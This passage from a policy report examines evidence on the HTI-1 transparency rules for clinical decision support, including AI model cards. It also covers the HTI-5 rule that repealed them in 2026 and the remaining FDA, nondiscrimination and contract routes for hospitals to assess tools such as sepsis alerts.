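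The 2025 figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Richwine and colleagues counted respondents who answered "don't know" as non-users, while the earlier analysis left them out. They put the use of predictive AI integrated with the record system at 57 percent, compared with 71 percent in 2024.

### Whether the rule changed anything

None of these surveys measured the effect of HTI-1. The association closed the 2024 survey three months before the deadline. Richwine and colleagues had data from after the deadline, but they studied adoption, not testing. A later rise in testing would still be weak evidence that the rule had worked, because hospitals were already testing more of their models in 2024. Some of that earlier rise could have come from preparation for HTI-1, which ONC had published by then, but the survey data are not enough to separate this from the effect of hospitals'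 growing experience with the tools.

A more informative study would compare models from health record developers, which had to come with attributes, with models from other companies, which did not. If HTI-1 had prompted hospitals to test or drop weak models, the change after January 2025 should have been larger for the health record developers' models.

No published study appears to have measured how complete the attributes were, or how often clinicians and governance committees read them. Researchers could repeat Lu and colleagues' audit of Epic's model briefs, but they would need a hospital or a developer to cooperate because the attributes are inside customers' software.

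Many organisations were still using the original version of the Epic sepsis model eight months after the deadline, so disclosure evidently had not led them to drop it. Some may have tested it locally and been satisfied, or found it costly to switch. It is not known what they could read about the model in their software.

No study has shown that HTI-1 improved or harmed patients' care. In December 2025, ONC acknowledged that it had "no publicly available evidence" of a benefit (Healthcare Dive, 2025). By then, developers had been under the full requirements for less than a year.

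## The repeal of the requirements and the policy that followed (December 2025 to December 2026)

HHS announced the HTI-5 proposal on 22 December 2025, less than a year after the main deadline for developers to comply with HTI-1. HHS linked the proposal to two of President Trump's aims, deregulation and American leadership in AI. In Executive Order 14192 of January 2025, Trump had told agencies to reduce what private companies spend on complying with federal rules. ONC took comments on the proposal until 27 February 2026.

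Decision support was a small part of the proposal, which would remove 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ONC argued that many of the criteria were no longer needed because developers had built the functions long ago and customers expected them. For example, certified software had recorded patients' family medical histories for more than 12 years, and ONC thought developers would keep the function without a rule. Other changes confirmed earlier decisions, such as one in June 2025 to relax enforcement of the rules on real-world testing.

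ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. It had given up much of the original plan, as Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported:

| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| AI "model card" | Remove | Removed |
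| Changes to information-blocking rules | Proposed | Deferred |
| Estimated savings from the whole rule | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC kept its basic privacy and security requirements and its usability and quality management requirements. ONC kept 20 of the criteria it had planned to remove, but repealed the model card requirement as planned.

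### What developers no longer have to do

The repeal covers three of the six parts of the decision support criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). Pennic lists them as part (iv), on source attributes; part (v), on accessing and editing the attributes; and part (vi), on intervention risk management. ONC also removed 170.402(b)(4), which required developers to keep the attributes and risk practices up to date. A developer that supplies a sepsis model will no longer need to describe the training data, analyse the model's risks or post a public summary of its practices.

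Parts (i) to (iii) are not on that list, so certified software must still let hospitals switch on both evidence-based and predictive DSIs and set them up according to the user's role. *Decision support interventions* shows that the software must also be able to run them on the medications, allergies and health problems listed in a referral summary from another provider.

ONC presented the change as the removal of AI model cards, but part (iv) also contained the 13 attributes for evidence-based DSIs. If ONC removed the whole part, as Pennic's list indicates, developers also no longer have to show the citation behind an alert based on a published guideline, a requirement that dates from 2012 and is unrelated to AI.

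The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the requirements still formally apply in early December. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress on major new rules, confirmed the date on 16 November. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* adds that three of the rule's amending instructions take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC's proposal had scheduled the decision support change for the rule's main effective date. GAO's task was only to check whether HHS had followed the required procedure.

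### The government's case

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, ONC gave three main reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Tom Keane, the National Coordinator, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

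The claim about clinicians is plausible, since a doctor with a few minutes for each patient is unlikely to read 31 items about an alert. But HTI-1 never depended on doctors reading them, so low use by doctors is weak evidence that the information was useless.

ONC was also right that no public evidence showed a benefit, but it said so before the full requirements had been in effect for a year. The lack of evidence was a reason both to doubt the rule's value and to study the rule before repealing it.

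The repeal will save little money for developers that supplied no predictive DSIs, so the argument about cost is stronger for developers with many models. ONC expects lower costs to bring new companies into the market and give hospitals more choice. Any companies drawn in by the repeal of the model card requirement would mostly be ones that want to sell predictive tools as part of certified software.

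ONC's argument that developers would keep useful functions without a rule is less convincing for model cards than for family histories. Removing an existing family history screen costs money and annoys customers. A model card needs new work whenever the developer releases or retrains a model, so a company could keep the model card screen but let its contents go out of date.

### What the savings figure covers

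The $1.55 billion estimate covers the whole rule, not only decision support. Pennic reports that it is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, starting in 2027, at a 7 percent discount rate. The present value of a constant, perpetual saving is the annual amount divided by the discount rate, and $108.1 million / 0.07 is about $1.54 billion. The annual figure is easier to compare with a developer's costs.

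Oddly, the estimated savings rose slightly after ONC decided to keep 20 of the criteria it had planned to remove. Either those criteria had contributed very little to the savings, or ONC changed its prices or assumptions between the two estimates. Either way, the total does not show how much the model card cost.

ONC's estimate for the proposal was also one-sided. It counted the time developers would save, which the eCQI Resource Center's *HHS Releases the HTI-5 Proposed Rule* puts at 1.4 million hours in the first year. The only cost it counted was $284,132 for the time an estimated 644 people would spend reading the proposal. It put no value on the information hospitals would lose, or on the work of getting it some other way. Yet in 2023 ONC had estimated benefits averaging $1.0 billion a year for the package of proposals that became HTI-1.

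### The opponents' case

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the model card opposed its removal. These comments came only from those who chose to write, so they don't measure the balance of opinion among hospitals. On the last day for comments, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) sent a letter about the model card that described HTI-1 as a response to the spread of automated decision-making tools trained on health records.

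Some commenters argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers of the model card. They said the people who needed it were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who could use it to decide whether to install a tool and later to check the tool's performance against the developer's description. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

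This argument fits the survey evidence that most hospitals using predictive AI had a committee to evaluate it, but having a committee does not prove that it read the attributes. The opponents gave a good explanation of who could use the information but had little evidence about who had used it.

Nonalgorithmic also points to WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records released through a lawsuit showed that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI companies in the pilot's first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and clinicians raised the share to 84 percent by approving more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

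The WISeR case is a good argument for checking how tools perform, but a weaker one for model cards. Records of actual decisions revealed the problems, and a description the developer wrote before the pilot might have revealed none of them.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of electronic health record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms. It said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and had dropped or deferred some proposals it had objected to. It expected the changes to certification to help both developers and health care providers. The statement did not mention model cards, so it is not evidence that every developer wanted them removed.

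### What the Food and Drug Administration covers

ONC's claim that other regulators are responsible for safety and bias is only partly right. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but Congress excluded some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as a heart monitor.
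- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A tumour detector that reads scans fails the first condition, so it is a device. A reminder that cites a published guideline usually meets all four. Predictive models that use only the health record are harder to classify, because their status depends largely on whether a clinician can check the reasoning.

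The fourth condition still gives companies that want to avoid FDA review a reason to explain their models to clinicians. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that software it does not regulate come with a plain-language description of its logic, the data behind it and the results of validation. Much of this overlaps with HTI-1's attributes. However, no one at the FDA checks the explanation before the product goes on sale.

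The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on decision support software in January 2026. It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It had previously expected such software to offer a list of options. More decision support can therefore reach hospitals without FDA review.

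HTI-1 covered tools for running a hospital, such as those that schedule appointments or handle bills. These tools are generally not medical devices, so FDA regulation is not a substitute for HTI-1 in their case.

### What the nondiscrimination rule asks of hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every hospital. A rule that HHS issued in May 2024 applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they use AI. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

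In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, leaving the duties concerning race, age and disability in place. In November 2026 *Nonalgorithmic* still described the rule as the only federal minimum standard for tools outside the FDA's device review.

Its minimum requirements differ from HTI-1's because they apply to the hospital, not the company that made the model, and they concern discrimination. A sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases in every group could satisfy them. A hospital searching for sensitive inputs could also overlook the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because its bias came from what it predicted, the cost of care. The ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but the hospital would have to look at the tool's results to discover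 the problem.

HHS also said this part of the rule does not apply to patient scheduling or billing tools, though the general ban on discrimination does. A biased scheduling model is therefore outside both the FDA's device rules and the specific duty to look for risky inputs.

Hospitals will often need the developer's help to comply with the nondiscrimination rule, since they cannot easily tell what information a purchased model uses. ONC cited that rule as a reason for repeal, although HTI-1's attributes had made it easier to comply with.

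### What a hospital can still ask about a sepsis alert

A hospital that wants to install a new sepsis model after 28 December can still ask the developer for everything HTI-1 required, but it will need a contract to insist on an answer. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and ask for them again each time the model is updated. Drummond Group, which tests and certifies health software, similarly expected in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* that contracts and market demand would keep some of the removed functions in use.

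A hospital can also use a contract to require more than the rule did. It could ask how the developer defined sepsis, whether the model uses antibiotic orders as an input, and how many cases it catches at the proposed alert threshold. The answers would have revealed much of what was wrong with Epic's first model. HTI-1 did not cover companies that sell their models separately from the record system, but the hospital could make the same demands of them.

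Hospitals differ in their power to bargain with developers. A large hospital system may have lawyers and data scientists who know what to ask for, while a small independent hospital may have to accept the developer's standard terms. Under HTI-1, both received the same minimum information about a model they got through their record developer.

The FDA may help hospitals assess sepsis software. Its 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, because clinicians may have too little time to check an urgent alert. If a company has obtained FDA authorisation, the hospital can read the agency's public summary of the evidence. If not, the hospital can ask the company why it believes it does not need authorisation.

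The hospital will have to do its own testing to see how the model performs on its patients, as it mostly did under HTI-1. It can also record which alerts clinicians override, which would help it decide whether to keep the model.

### ONC's policy on AI since the proposal

ONC has shifted its focus from describing AI tools to giving them access to data. It mainly relies on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides a record into small units, such as a patient, a test result or a prescription. Other software can request or change one unit through a programming interface without exchanging a whole document. ONC calls HTI-5 a foundation for future certification requirements based on FHIR.

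ONC hopes that developers will combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting language models to outside data and tools. A model could use this connection to look up a patient's recent blood results before answering a doctor's question. ONC's proposal referred to "artificial intelligence" solutions of this kind, but the final rule uses the term "super intelligence" in the same passage.

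ONC also wants interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions". An AI system could then add information to a record as well as read it, so a mistake could reach everyone who used the record later. HTI-5 does not yet require any of this.

As a more immediate step, ONC had proposed stating in the information-blocking rules that "access" and "use" of health data include automated means, such as autonomous AI systems. A health record company that obstructed a legitimate request from such a system would have found it harder to argue that the rules did not apply. Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) that ONC delayed its decisions on information blocking.

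In December 2025, HHS issued a request for information on the adoption and use of AI in clinical care, with replies due by 23 February 2026, according to the National Law Review. In June, HHS leaders said people in health care wanted the department to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies, support them in adopting and governing AI, and help them evaluate tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Four months later, ONC repealed the only requirement in its certification programme that made developers supply information for such evaluations.

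The office has also returned to its old name, ONC. In the final rule, it replaced the ASTP/ONC title in its regulations on the national network for exchanging health records.
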